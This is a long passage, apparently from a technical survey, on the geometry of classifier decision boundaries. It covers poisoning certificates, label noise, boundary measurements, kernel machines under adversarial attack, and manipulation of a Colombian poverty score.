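A certificate proves a lower bound on how many training examples must change to alter a prediction. One simple method splits the training set into separate parts, trains one network on each part and takes a majority vote. If 40 of 50 networks vote for one class and 10 for another, the lead is 30. Each changed example belongs to one part, so it can alter at most one vote and reduce the lead by at most 2. Fourteen changed examples therefore cannot change the outcome. However, each network learns from only a fiftieth of the data, and the guarantee covers the vote, not a single network trained on all the data.

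*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) gives certificates against an attacker who can replace any n training examples. The method tracks a range of possible parameters through training instead of a single set. Suppose each training step limits every example's gradient to length 1, averages 100 of these gradients and multiplies the average by 0.1. Replacing one example can change the average by at most 0.02, so it moves the parameters by at most 0.002 in the first step. In later steps, the gradients of the unchanged examples also become uncertain because they depend on the parameters, so the range widens.

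Certified accuracy is a proven lower bound on the share of test inputs that keep the correct label under every permitted attack. It may be well below the accuracy after the worst real attack, because the calculated range of model parameters can include values that no attack could produce. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* describes earlier certificates for neural networks as incomplete for this reason. It claims to give the first general method that is both sound and complete for standard training, meaning that it certifies a prediction if and only if no permitted attack can change it. Mixed-integer programmes can take exponential time in the worst case, so exact certification may be practical only for small problems.

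### Wrong labels and hidden errors

Label noise consists of labels that are wrong but not maliciously chosen. Networks can often fit such labels perfectly and still classify new inputs accurately, which researchers call benign overfitting. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) tested whether this overfitting harms robust accuracy.

Their simplest data set started from one image of a 0 and one of a 1. Each of the 4,000 training examples was a copy of one of these images with random noise added to its pixels. They flipped a share of the labels, trained a network and attacked it with l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.25. When the pixel noise was weak, the copies were too similar for the network to fit the wrong labels, and both ordinary and adversarial error stayed low. When the pixel noise was strong, the network fitted every label, and over a range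 of label-noise rates its adversarial error rose sharply while its ordinary test error stayed close to 0.

On the full MNIST set, error under attack also rose sharply as the share of random labels grew, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly. In the network's learned feature space, most adversarial examples from the simple data set lay close to mislabelled training points of the opposite class. Adversarial examples were far fewer early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

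If some training labels are wrong, adding more data can make a classifier much less robust without affecting its accuracy. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly over a line of length 100, all have the same true label, and 1% of training labels are wrong. A classifier can fit every training label by giving each mislabelled point a region of almost no width, so its error on new inputs is almost 0. However, any input within 0.1 of a mislabelled point can be pushed into one of these regions by a shift of at most 0.1. With 1,000 training points, ten are mislabelled, and about 2% of inputs are that close to one. With 50,000 training points, about 500 are mislabelled, and the share of inputs rises to about 63%.

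Paleka and Sanyal prove a general version. Suppose that N balls of radius ρ/2 cover all possible inputs, and that each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training examples is at least

(8N/η) × ln(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the labels has an error within ρ of at least a quarter of inputs. The reason is that, with enough data, mislabelled examples probably occur in all the balls that matter, and any two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart.

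For images, the theorem requires far too much data to explain the experiments. For l-infinity perturbations of 0.2, it takes 5⁷⁸⁴ (about 10⁵⁴⁸) balls to cover all possible MNIST images, but networks trained on 50,000 images already show the effect. Paleka and Sanyal also prove that no theorem that holds for all classifiers and distributions can be much better. On a high-dimensional sphere, some classifiers can fit an exponentially large training set with wrong labels and still be robust almost everywhere.

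Real networks must therefore do something worse than fit the wrong labels with the smallest possible regions. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate one possibility with data on a line in the plane. Each wrong region is shaped like a T, with a narrow stem that touches the line at the mislabelled point and a wide bar just above the line. Ordinary inputs under the bar get the right label, but a small upward move takes them into the wrong region. This resembles the dimpled-manifold account, in which the shortest path across the boundary also leads away from the data.

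The effect of wrong labels also depends on which images have them. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on CIFAR images labelled by people, who got about 9% of the labels wrong for CIFAR-10 and 40% for CIFAR-100. At the same error rates, random wrong labels made the networks more vulnerable than human mistakes did. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human mistakes was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. The images that people mislabelled tended to be unusual, so fewer other images were probably close to them.

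Label noise can reduce ordinary accuracy. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% to 60% of labels flipped first gained and then lost accuracy on correctly labelled images, with a sharper fall at higher noise rates. But label noise can also improve robustness. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) studies a setting in which flipping some training labels lowered the error under attack, because it steered training away from a maximum-margin solution that generalised poorly. The paper does not recommend this as a defence.

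Label noise may also change which features a network uses. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes three network designs trained on photographs with 20% to 100% of the labels assigned at random. With more noise, the networks lost their preference for low-frequency features, which the paper treats as more robust.

Removing wrong labels would not be enough to make networks robust. Sanyal and colleagues found that networks trained on correctly labelled clusters had simpler boundaries than a 1-NN classifier, and that these boundaries lay much closer to the data. Adversarial training leaves only some wrong labels unfitted. When Sanyal and colleagues randomised the labels of 15% of MNIST, an adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had randomised labels. About 8,100 of the 60,000 training labels would have been wrong, so the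 network still fitted most of the wrong labels.

### Training the same network again

Even without any corruption, two training runs can produce different boundaries. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) measured this difference on CIFAR-10 in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*. They chose 500 sets of three training images, took the plane through each set, and compared the labels that two networks gave to 2,500 points in each plane. Agreement is the average share of points with the same label. The table gives results for networks trained with standard gradient descent on random batches. The first two designs are convolutional, and the other two divide an image into patches.

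| Network | Agreement between runs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Higher accuracy does not guarantee higher agreement between runs. The MLP-Mixer was more accurate than the vision transformer, but its runs agreed less. The convolutional networks had similar decision regions, while the patch-based networks and a fully connected network differed from them and from each other. Wider convolutional networks agreed more between runs, and the widest had the highest agreement of all.

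Most points in these planes are blends of images, so the figures do not measure how often networks disagree on real photographs. Two networks can disagree on a test image only if at least one is wrong, so two ResNet-18 networks with 95.3% accuracy can disagree on at most 9.4% of test images. They disagreed on 16.3% of the points in the planes, so their boundaries must differ more in the space between images than at the images themselves.

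Somepalli and colleagues also varied the width of a ResNet-18 after giving 20% of the training images wrong labels. The standard network has 64 filters in its first layers. With about ten, the network could only just fit most of the training data. At that width, the decision regions broke into many small pieces, runs disagreed most and test error peaked. Much wider networks also fitted almost all the wrong labels, but their regions were smoother and the runs agreed again. The pattern was similar when the starting parameters were fixed and the training sample was drawn at random, so instability at this width does not depend on the source of the randomness.

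The distance from an image to the edge of its region, measured in random directions, also grew as the network widened beyond ten filters, even for mislabelled images. Test error fell while the regions around mislabelled images grew, which suggests that the extra fragments had caused more of the error than those regions had. Distances in random directions are a poor guide to the shortest distance to the boundary.

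Averaging the scores of several runs cancels some of this variation. Geiger and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 that were slightly wider than necessary to fit the training data. Single networks had average accuracies of 67% to 72%, and combining the scores of 20 networks raised accuracy to about 80.5%. So for at least 8% of the test images, the combined score corrected a mistake that a typical single network made.

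Two classifiers can also have the same accuracy but disagree about individuals. In the balanced example, classifiers with boundaries at −0.1 and +0.1 both have an error rate of 16.0%, but they label 4.8% of cases differently. If x described loan applicants, someone at 0.05 would get a loan from the first classifier and a refusal from the second, and the error rates would give no reason to prefer either decision.

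### Deleting examples and fine-tuning

Deleting a training point that is not a support vector leaves an SVM unchanged. Neural networks have no such simple rule, so researchers estimate a training example's influence on a test input. This influence is the probability that a network labels the input correctly when trained with the example, minus the probability when trained without it.

Sanyal and colleagues used influence estimates by Zhang and Feldman to find unusual test images that closely resembled one training image and little else in their class. An ordinary network classified both images in each pair correctly, while an adversarially trained one got both wrong. A network may classify such a test image correctly only because of a single training example. Misclassifying that one test image would reduce accuracy on a 10,000-image test set by only 0.01 percentage points. They picked the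 pairs by eye from lists of influential images, so the pairs can't be used to estimate how common this is.

*Abstract Gradient Training* extends its certificates to unlearning, the removal of chosen training examples' effect from a trained model. If a certificate proves that deleting any n or fewer examples cannot change a prediction, fully retraining the model without them would give the same prediction.

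Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished network on new examples. After one small gradient step on an example u, the score at another input x changes by approximately

step size × (−slope of the loss at u) × Θ(x, u)

The slope is the rate at which the loss changes with the score. The neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, u), is the dot product of the score's parameter gradients at x and u. Geiger and colleagues use it to describe how very wide networks train. The boundary shift is the change in score divided by the length of the input gradient.

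For a linear classifier, Θ(x, u) is x·u + 1 and the formula is exact. Suppose someone fine-tunes the four-point SVM on the query z = (1.2, 0.9), now labelled positive, using the hinge loss and a step size of 0.1.

| Point | Label | Score before | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | positive | −0.25 | 0.075 | 0.40 |
| A | positive | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.68 |
| C | positive | 1.50 | 2.35 | 3.20 |
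| B | negative | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.80 |
| D | negative | −1.00 | −0.30 | 0.40 |

The first step corrects the classification of z, but it changes D's score more than twice as much as z's and reduces D's distance from the boundary from 0.89 to 0.25. After the second step, the classifier gets D wrong, although D's label has not changed. Training a new SVM on all five points would avoid this, because the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 0.75 classifies them all correctly.

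Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues observed a similar effect on a larger scale when further training on low-frequency images reduced accuracy on high-frequency ones.

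## Measurements of boundaries in trained classifiers

The length of the shortest label-changing perturbation gives little information about the boundary's shape. The boundary may be close in one direction or in many, flat or curved nearby, and large or small in total area. Researchers have measured each of these properties in trained networks, mostly on small images.

### Close crossings in many directions

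Paiton and colleagues searched for 50 perturbations per image, each at a right angle to all the earlier ones. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and two network designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. For each design they compared an ordinarily trained network with an adversarially trained one. The search works as follows:

1. Find the shortest perturbation that changes the label and keeps every pixel value within the permitted range.
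2. Find the shortest such perturbation at a right angle to all those found so far. Repeat until there are 50.
3. Choose 100 random directions in the space spanned by the first n perturbations, and locate the boundary along each one by repeated halving.

The search is greedy because it never revisits an earlier perturbation. At each step, it only approximates the shortest perturbation. The table shows how many of the 100 images had a boundary crossing within a given l2 length along the first and tenth perturbations. The counts follow from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for ResNet-50.

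| Length | Ordinary training: first | Ordinary: tenth | Adversarial training: first | Adversarial: tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

Adversarial training raised the median length of the first perturbation from just over 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1. Under ordinary training, 89 images had ten perturbations at right angles to one another that each crossed the boundary within a distance of 0.25. The training method affected these distances far more than the network design did. The two designs gave similar distances under ordinary training, and the WideResNet's were somewhat larger under adversarial training.

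An exact search could not find 50 such crossings for a linear classifier. The shortest path to a flat boundary runs along its normal, and directions perpendicular to the normal never reach the boundary because they are parallel to it. With ten classes, each class has at most nine flat pieces of boundary, one for each other class, so the search would stop after at most nine perturbations. An inexact search could find more, but they would be much longer. If the first perturbation is 10 degrees off the normal of a flat boundary, it is only 1.5% too long, but a later one perpendicular to it must be at least 5.8 times the distance to the boundary. The boundaries of these networks must therefore bend around the images in some directions.

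### Pockets and protrusions

Paiton and colleagues argue that their results contradict the suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples occupy isolated pockets. They argue that the results also contradict the idea, from a 2019 paper by Yu and colleagues, that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause adversarial examples.

The random directions in step 3 test for protrusions. Suppose two perturbations at right angles both reach the boundary at a length of 0.2. If a flat piece of boundary passes through both crossing points, its distance from the image in the direction halfway between them is 0.14. If each crossing is the tip of a narrow spike, the boundary in that direction is much further away than 0.2. In most cases the distance changed smoothly between the perturbations, but in some the boundary was much further away in the directions between them.

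The evidence against isolated pockets is also good, but it doesn't show that adversarial examples are common. Fifty directions are 1.6% of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. By the square-root rule for random subspaces, the projection of a random perturbation onto those directions is typically about 13% as long as the perturbation itself. The wrongly labeled regions can therefore be wide and continuous in the chosen directions, even though random noise rarely reaches them.

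Search errors mostly make the boundary look too far away, but leaving out distant crossings makes it look too close. Paiton and colleagues left out random directions in which the boundary lay outside the permitted pixel range. This removed up to 60% of directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one, and the boundary was probably farther away than average in those directions.

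The sample of 100 images is small, and both networks classified all of them correctly. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has the same ordinary accuracy, 90.8%, as the one Ilyas and colleagues tested. At a perturbation length of 0.5, the new search implies a robust accuracy of 65.4%, whereas Ilyas and colleagues measured 70.9%. The difference could reflect a stronger search, but the sampling error for 100 images is about 4 points. Paiton and colleagues trained no repeat networks for CIFAR-10, but on MNIST, five networks trained from different random seeds gave similar results.

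On MNIST the search found fewer than 30 perturbations for more than 95% of the images, probably because many pixels are already at the edge of the permitted range. This range also caused a problem for earlier counts. Some researchers had constructed perturbations at right angles to each other and then clipped pixel values that fell outside the range, which changes a perturbation's direction. When Paiton and colleagues checked one such method on 100 MNIST images, no pair of perturbations was still exactly at a right angle.

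### Curvature near the images

A surface can be flat in one direction and curved in another, like the side of a cylinder. Let F be the score gap between two classes, so that their boundary lies where F = 0. For a direction v of length 1 along the boundary, the curvature is, apart from its sign,

curvature along v = v·Hv / |∇F|

where H is the matrix of F's second derivatives. For a circle of radius r, F is x₁² + x₂² − r². Then v·Hv is 2 and |∇F| is 2r, so the curvature is 1/r, as it should be. In a ReLU network H is 0 inside every linear region, so the formula would give 0 and miss the bends between regions. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained new networks with a smooth activation function for this measurement. These networks had nearly the same accuracy as the ReLU versions.

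The curvature measurements covered 50 images, with ten perturbations each. Positive curvature means the boundary bends around the image like a bowl, and negative curvature means it bends away. Every boundary point had directions of both kinds, but in ordinary networks the average curvature was usually negative. The boundary was more curved near adversarial examples than between two test images. It was also more curved in the directions of the perturbations than in random directions. Part of this last difference comes from how the perturbation directions were chosen, because the search looks for directions in which the boundary stays close, and a flat boundary has few of them.

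These results fit the curvature measurements in the 2017 study by Fawzi and colleagues that also tested blends of images. According to Mickisch and colleagues, that study found that boundaries near natural images are flat in most directions and curved in only a few, with a bias toward negative curvature.

Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially near the images. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Shamir and colleagues that adversarial training mainly deepens dimples, since a deeper dimple is more curved unless it also becomes wider. However, a flatter boundary can still bend more relative to its distance from the image, and the square-root rule depends on the product of curvature and distance. For example, if adversarial training reduces the curvature from 1 to 0.25 and increases the distance from 0.1 to 0.8, the product rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

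Paiton and colleagues also claim that earlier curvature formulas are wrong. They tested two of them on spheres of radius r, where every curvature should be 1/r. One formula, from a 2016 paper by Poole and colleagues, had an average error of exactly 1/(rn) in n dimensions. A sphere in n dimensions has only n − 1 curvatures, but the formula also returns a value for the direction perpendicular to the surface. If that extra value were 0 and the others were correct, the average error would be exactly the one they found. For an image with 3,072 coordinates, one extra 0 makes almost no difference.

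The other formula, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, did much worse. For a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, where the true curvature is 0.1, its average error was about 150,000. As printed, the formula does not scale the gradient to length 1 before using it to remove the perpendicular direction. The omission may be a misprint, and Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier measurements could still be correct for the cases they covered.

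### Flat locally, complex overall

A boundary that is flat near every image can still have a complicated shape overall. In a 10 × 10 square divided into a checkerboard of two classes, with cells of side 1, the boundary is 0.5 from the centre of each cell and flat at the nearest point. Yet the boundaries inside the square have a total length of 180, compared with 10 for a straight line across it. This boundary could be classed as simple based on its curvature at the nearest crossing, but complex based on its total length or the number of regions. Studies of adversarially trained networks that use these different measures could therefore reach different findings without contradicting each other.

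For the 100 CIFAR-10 images, Paiton and colleagues recorded which wrong classes the 50 perturbations led to. After adversarial training, these classes were more varied for eight of the ten original classes in ResNet-50, even though its boundary was flatter, but for only six in the WideResNet. The greater variety hints that the boundary as a whole became more complex, but doesn't prove it, because the perturbations were also longer after adversarial training and could reach regions that had been out of range.

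### Measuring the size of the boundary

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate the boundary's total size within a chosen part of the input space. They call this size its volume, although in three dimensions it would be an area. Their method uses a formula published by Hermann Weyl in 1939. For a smooth boundary and a small distance ε,

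volume of all points within ε of the boundary ≈ 2ε × size of the boundary

In a unit square, the strip of points within 0.01 of a straight boundary of length 1 has an area of 0.02. For a winding boundary of length 3, the area is about 0.06. The share of random points that fall in the strip therefore gives an estimate of the boundary's length. With 10,000 points and a true share of 2%, the standard error of the estimated share is 0.14 percentage points. This error does not depend on the number of dimensions, so the method is usable for images.

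Burfitt and colleagues use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to decide whether a point is within ε of the boundary. This attack changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and they count the point as within ε if its label changes. They propose sampling points from the whole range of possible images, from small cubes around the training images, or from cubes around boundary points that lie between training images of different classes.

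In experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, researchers varied the amount of dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training. Among convolutional networks, the more accurate ones had smaller boundaries. For fully connected networks, the relationship depended on the data set and the training procedure. A smaller boundary therefore accompanies better accuracy in networks whose design suits the task, but the experiments don't establish that it causes better accuracy, since dropout also changes other things.

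FGSM can also make a boundary look too small because it takes only a single step and so misses some crossings, and every miss lowers the estimate. Burfitt and colleagues noticed that in networks trained long past their best test loss, the gradient at points far from the boundary was often so small that the computer rounded it to 0, so FGSM left the image unchanged. They warn that this makes the method less reliable away from the training data.

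Weyl's formula requires l2 distances, but FGSM works in the l-infinity norm. Burfitt and colleagues prove that for randomly oriented flat boundaries in many dimensions, the ratio of the l2 distance to the l-infinity distance is almost constant, so comparisons between networks should be unaffected. (The printed limit of the ratio is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, but the ratio cannot be below 1, because a change is never shorter in l2 than in l-infinity. A factor of √n seems to be missing, which would make the ratio about 44 for CIFAR-10.) Trained boundaries, however, are not randomly oriented. If half of the pixels have no effect on a network's output, the ratio falls by about 29%, and the estimated size of the boundary falls by the same proportion even if its true size is unchanged.

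### Boundaries that approach the images during training

Mickisch and colleagues tracked the distance from images to the decision boundary during training, using DeepFool on 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images after each pass through the data. They tested convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and all showed a similar pattern. Before training, the boundary was very close to the images. The average distance jumped after the first pass, then declined and never returned to that peak. It kept declining after the error rates were low. The distances were about the same for training and test images.

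With adversarial training, the average distance stayed fairly high and declined much less. Under both kinds of training, misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and their distance to it shrank as training continued.

DeepFool gives only upper bounds on the distance to the boundary, but this probably does not explain the decline in average distance. Very small gradients late in training would make the attack less efficient and the estimated distances longer. The changing mix of images does not explain the decline either, because the averages include fewer misclassified images as the network makes fewer mistakes, which alone would raise the averages.

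Mickisch and colleagues consider two explanations and find evidence against both. The first is overfitting. They argue that overfitting should raise test error, but test error fell as the boundary approached the data. Boundary tilting weakens this argument, because it can bring a boundary very close to the data with hardly any effect on test error. The second explanation is that the networks lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust. They respond that adversarial training kept the boundary further from the data in networks of the same design. But adversarial training often lowers ordinary accuracy, as it did for the ResNet-50 above, so this result may not show that a network of that design can be both accurate and robust.

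The experiments by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest another explanation. If a network learns more informative features as training goes on, each feature can bring the boundary closer to the data along its own direction while also improving accuracy. There would then be no reason to expect the boundary to move away again once the error is low. Testing this would require measuring distances in separate frequency bands after every epoch.

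The decline is compatible with the finding that more accurate networks have smaller boundaries, because a boundary's distance from the data and its size are different properties. In the tilting example, the upright and tilted boundaries are both flat and have almost the same length inside a square centred on the origin, but the tilted one is about 100 times closer to the data.

### Kernel machines compared with networks

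Distances also depend on the type of classifier. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared neural networks with several classifiers whose scores, like those of an SVM, are weighted sums of kernel similarities. The neural networks included LeNet, a small convolutional network, and WideResNet-28-10, a much larger one. Among the kernel classifiers, kernel logistic regression chooses the weights using the logistic loss, and kernel ridge regression uses squared error. They tested both the Gaussian kernel and the Laplacian kernel, exp(−|u − v|/σ), which has a sharp peak at zero distance.

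The table gives accuracies on Fashion-MNIST under a PGD attack in the l-infinity norm. None of these classifiers had adversarial training. A perturbation of 1/255 changes each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 256.

| Classifier | No attack | 1/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 93.6% | 77.6% | 0.0% |
| LeNet | 90.5% | 84.0% | 26.9% |
| Ridge regression, Laplacian | 90.3% | 88.6% | 66.3% |
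| SVM, Laplacian | 90.0% | 88.4% | 69.1% |
| SVM, Gaussian | 89.6% | 86.3% | 50.7% |
| Logistic regression, Laplacian | 88.2% | 86.6% | 73.0% |
| Logistic regression, Gaussian | 87.0% | 85.6% | 72.3% |

When each pixel was changed by a single brightness level, the classifier that had been the most accurate became the least accurate. The kernel machines lost accuracy much more slowly. Without an attack, the Laplacian SVM had almost the same accuracy as LeNet, while Gaussian logistic regression was 3.6 points less accurate than LeNet and 6.6 points less than the WideResNet.

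The most striking results are on KMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters from classical Japanese texts. With perturbations of up to 40/255, or 16% of the brightness range, Gaussian logistic regression kept an accuracy of 73.4%. An adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0%, and an adversarially trained fully connected network 20.1%. Yadav and colleagues give 16.2% for a Gaussian SVM in their main text, but in their detailed results they list 3.9% for an SVM with the same kernel and perturbation size.

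This comparison disadvantages the LeNet, which was adversarially trained with perturbations of only 16/255. But the kernel machine also does better when boundary distances are estimated for individual images, which does not require choosing one perturbation size. Yadav and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that changed each classifier's label for each of 423 KMNIST test images. The median perturbation was nearly twice as large for Gaussian logistic regression as for the adversarially trained networks.

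Which type of classifier does better also depends on the size of the attack. On KMNIST, the WideResNet has 98.6% accuracy without an attack, and Laplacian ridge regression has 92.6%. The WideResNet is still ahead at 12/255, with 84.2% against 82.5%, but at 20/255 it falls to 30.7% while ridge regression is at 69.5%. For small perturbations, the WideResNet is the better choice on KMNIST but not on Fashion-MNIST.

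Yadav and colleagues also developed a form of adversarial training for kernel machines. For two classes and l-infinity perturbations of up to ε, it approximately solves this problem:

minimise Σ loss(f(xᵢ)) + ε Σ |∇f(xᵢ)|₁ + (λ/2)|f|²

|∇f(xᵢ)|₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes of the score at a training point, and |f|² is the usual regularisation term for a kernel classifier. The middle term, which approximates the most that a perturbation can add to the loss, makes the score flatter at the training points. The multi-class version had an accuracy on KMNIST of 88.4% without an attack and 82.4% under an attack at 20/255. LeNet and the WideResNet reached 95.5% and 98.6% without an attack, so the robustness comes with considerably lower ordinary accuracy.

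### Weaker results on photographs

The advantage of kernel machines shrinks on colour photographs. For CIFAR-10, Yadav and colleagues report results on only five two-class tasks, such as telling aeroplanes from frogs. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of them, by at most 4 points. LeNet matched the kernel machines under l2 attacks and was more robust under l-infinity attacks. These results conflict with the paper's statement, in the same discussion, that kernel machines were consistently more robust than both types of network on CIFAR-10.

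On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, a Gaussian kernel machine classified 62.6% of unperturbed images correctly. Yadav and colleagues modified it into a recursive feature machine, which repeatedly stretches the input space in the directions where the score changes most. Accuracy on unperturbed images rose to 82.5%, but accuracy under perturbations of size 8/255 fell from 34.4% to 21.3%. Stretching a direction makes the kernel more sensitive to changes along it, so learning useful features also moved the boundary closer to many images.

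Earlier studies disagree about how robust kernel machines are. Yadav and colleagues cite a 2021 thesis by Wang, which found that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust, and a 2017 paper by Han and Rubinstein, which found that Gaussian SVMs withstood gradient attacks much better when the kernel was carefully made less smooth. Yadav and colleagues also found that a shorter length scale σ made their classifiers more robust, so part of the disagreement may come from how each study chose σ.

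### Whether flat scores mislead the attacks

A shorter length scale also makes a Gaussian score flatter far from the training points, and a flat score can make an attack fail even when the boundary is close. Yadav and colleagues used two kinds of attack, both of which rely on the slope of the loss close to the current input. PGD, including the version in the standard package AutoAttack, follows the gradient of the loss. SPSA estimates the gradient from the loss at pairs of nearby inputs, in which every pixel is within 0.001 of its current value.

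A rough calculation shows when this information disappears. Suppose σ = 1 and the closest training point is 6 away from the input. The similarity is exp(−18), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and its slope is about 9 × 10⁻⁸. With a weight of 1 on that training point, the two losses that SPSA compares typically differ by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the ten classes have nearly equal scores, each loss is about 2.3. Single-precision arithmetic cannot distinguish numbers near 2.3 that differ by less than about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so SPSA estimates a slope of zero. PGD still works with the tiny gradient because it uses only the gradient's direction. Beyond a distance of about 14σ, however, the similarity rounds to 0, and PGD has no gradient to follow.

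Yadav and colleagues used cross-entropy as the loss in all their attacks, which causes a different problem when a classifier is very confident. If the correct class's score leads by 20 points, its computed probability rounds to 1 and the slope of the loss may round to 0, even if the score itself changes steeply. An attack that lowers the score margin directly would avoid this.

Yadav and colleagues cite SPSA's weaker performance than PGD as evidence that flat or misleading gradients did not inflate their results. This comparison can reveal a severe failure of PGD, but SPSA was often too weak to reveal a smaller one. Against the Laplacian SVM on KMNIST at 40/255, accuracy was 69.2% under SPSA and 11.4% under PGD, so PGD could have missed many crossings and still looked much stronger. For Gaussian logistic regression without adversarial training, they report the SPSA comparison on Fashion-MNIST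 and on QMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but not on KMNIST, the source of the 73.4% figure.

In the same study, PGD clearly failed on one classifier, the Laplacian version of a random feature classifier, which replaces a kernel with many randomly chosen features to save computation. SPSA reduced this classifier's accuracy far more than PGD did, so Yadav and colleagues warn against trusting its apparent robustness. They think PGD should work well on full kernel machines because the loss is smooth, but they acknowledge that attacks designed for networks might overestimate the robustness of kernel machines.

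As the permitted perturbation on Fashion-MNIST grows from 32/255 to 55/255, the accuracy of the Laplacian SVM drops from 12.7% to 0.3%, while that of Laplacian logistic regression drops only from 33.8% to 26.0%. The levelling off for logistic regression could be real, but it would also occur if PGD were stuck on about a quarter of the images.

The exact results for 1-NN suggest that at least part of the advantage is real. They don't rely on an attack that could fail, and they show a large advantage over a network on MNIST, though only a small one on Fashion-MNIST. When σ is small and the weights are of similar size, the nearest training point dominates a Gaussian score, so the classifier behaves much like 1-NN. One could therefore check the KMNIST figure directly by finding the nearest 1-NN crossing for each test image, testing whether it also changes the kernel machine's label, and, if so,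 shortening the perturbation by checking labels alone. Any label change within 40/255 on an image that PGD failed to change would lower the 73.4%, however flat the scores are.

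## Observations of classifiers in use

Someone who changes an input to a deployed classifier still needs the input to serve its purpose. A phishing page, for example, has to look enough like a bank's login page to fool a customer. Some measurements also constrain one another. If a network record lists ten packets with an average size of 500 bytes, the total must be 5,000 bytes, so an attacker can't change the total without also changing the packet count or the average size.

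Restrictions like these cannot shrink the smallest change that crosses the boundary, and they sometimes make crossing impossible. The linear SVM from the four-point example has the score x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1, and the query z = (1.2, 0.9) is 0.224 from its boundary. If only x₂ can change, the distance is 0.5. If x₁ is fixed and x₂ can only increase, no change makes z positive.

People who change a classifier's input tend to learn little about the result. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, call a system "invisible" if its ordinary users may not know whether, when or why it acted. If labels arrive immediately, repeatedly halving an interval known to contain a boundary crossing locates the crossing to within 1% of the interval's length in seven queries. If each label takes a day to arrive and the developers retrain the classifier in the meantime,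 the seven labels may reflect different boundaries.

Network intrusion detectors, which look for malicious network traffic, combine these obstacles. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that attacks on these detectors are especially impractical when the models keep changing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that real attackers lack the model's gradients and that the detectors are not designed for outsiders to query. It considers blind perturbations the most practical attacks because they need neither gradients nor queries.

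### A poverty score before and after its formula became known

From 1994 to 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households and gave each family a poverty score from 0 (poorest) to 100. The score was a weighted combination of answers about housing, utilities, education, income and family members, so with a cutoff it worked much like a linear classifier. Urban families scoring 47 or less were eligible for subsidised health insurance.

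In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found that a sharp drop in the number of people just above the eligibility cutoff appeared when local officials learned the scoring formula, which the central government had released to them sometime after July 1997. In a 2010 draft covering about 18 million people in urban areas, they estimated the density of scores on each side of the cutoff of 47 and measured the gap between the two estimates.

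| Year | Drop in density at 47 |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.03 |
| 1995 | 0.08 |
| 1996 | 0.08 |
| 1997 | 0.02 |
| 1998 | 0.87 |
| 1999 | 1.21 |
| 2000 | 1.42 |
| 2001 | 1.68 |
| 2002 | 1.57 |
| 2003 | 1.55 |

The unit appears to be the percentage of people per point of score. A drop of 1.5 could mean, for example, that 4% of people had scores just below the cutoff and 2.5% had scores just above it. The estimates for the first four years are not statistically significant, but all later ones are significant at the 1% level.

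Local politicians had already used the programme in a different way before 1998. Many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose before mayoral elections, but extra interviews alone do not make scores cluster at 47.

### Separating manipulation from real poverty

A recession could also have pushed more families below the cutoff, and Colombia's economy shrank by 4.2% in 1999. To check this, Camacho and Conover calculated the same score from independent household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003. People had no incentive to manipulate these surveys, and the scores showed no drop at 47 in any of the three years. The 1993 survey used almost the same questions as the official interviews, and its score distribution closely resembled the official one for 1994. By 2003, the two sources differed greatly.

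To check whether the formula alone could have produced the jump, Camacho and Conover counted the combinations of answers that lead to each score, about 16 billion in total. They did not find far more combinations just below 47 than just above it. This check treats all combinations as equally likely, which is not true of real answers, but the survey data do not depend on that assumption. The jump also does not appear to come from officials getting better at finding poor families. Apart from peaks around elections, the number of interviews in richer and poorer neighbourhoods stayed fairly constant, and the municipalities that conducted interviews did not become poorer on average.

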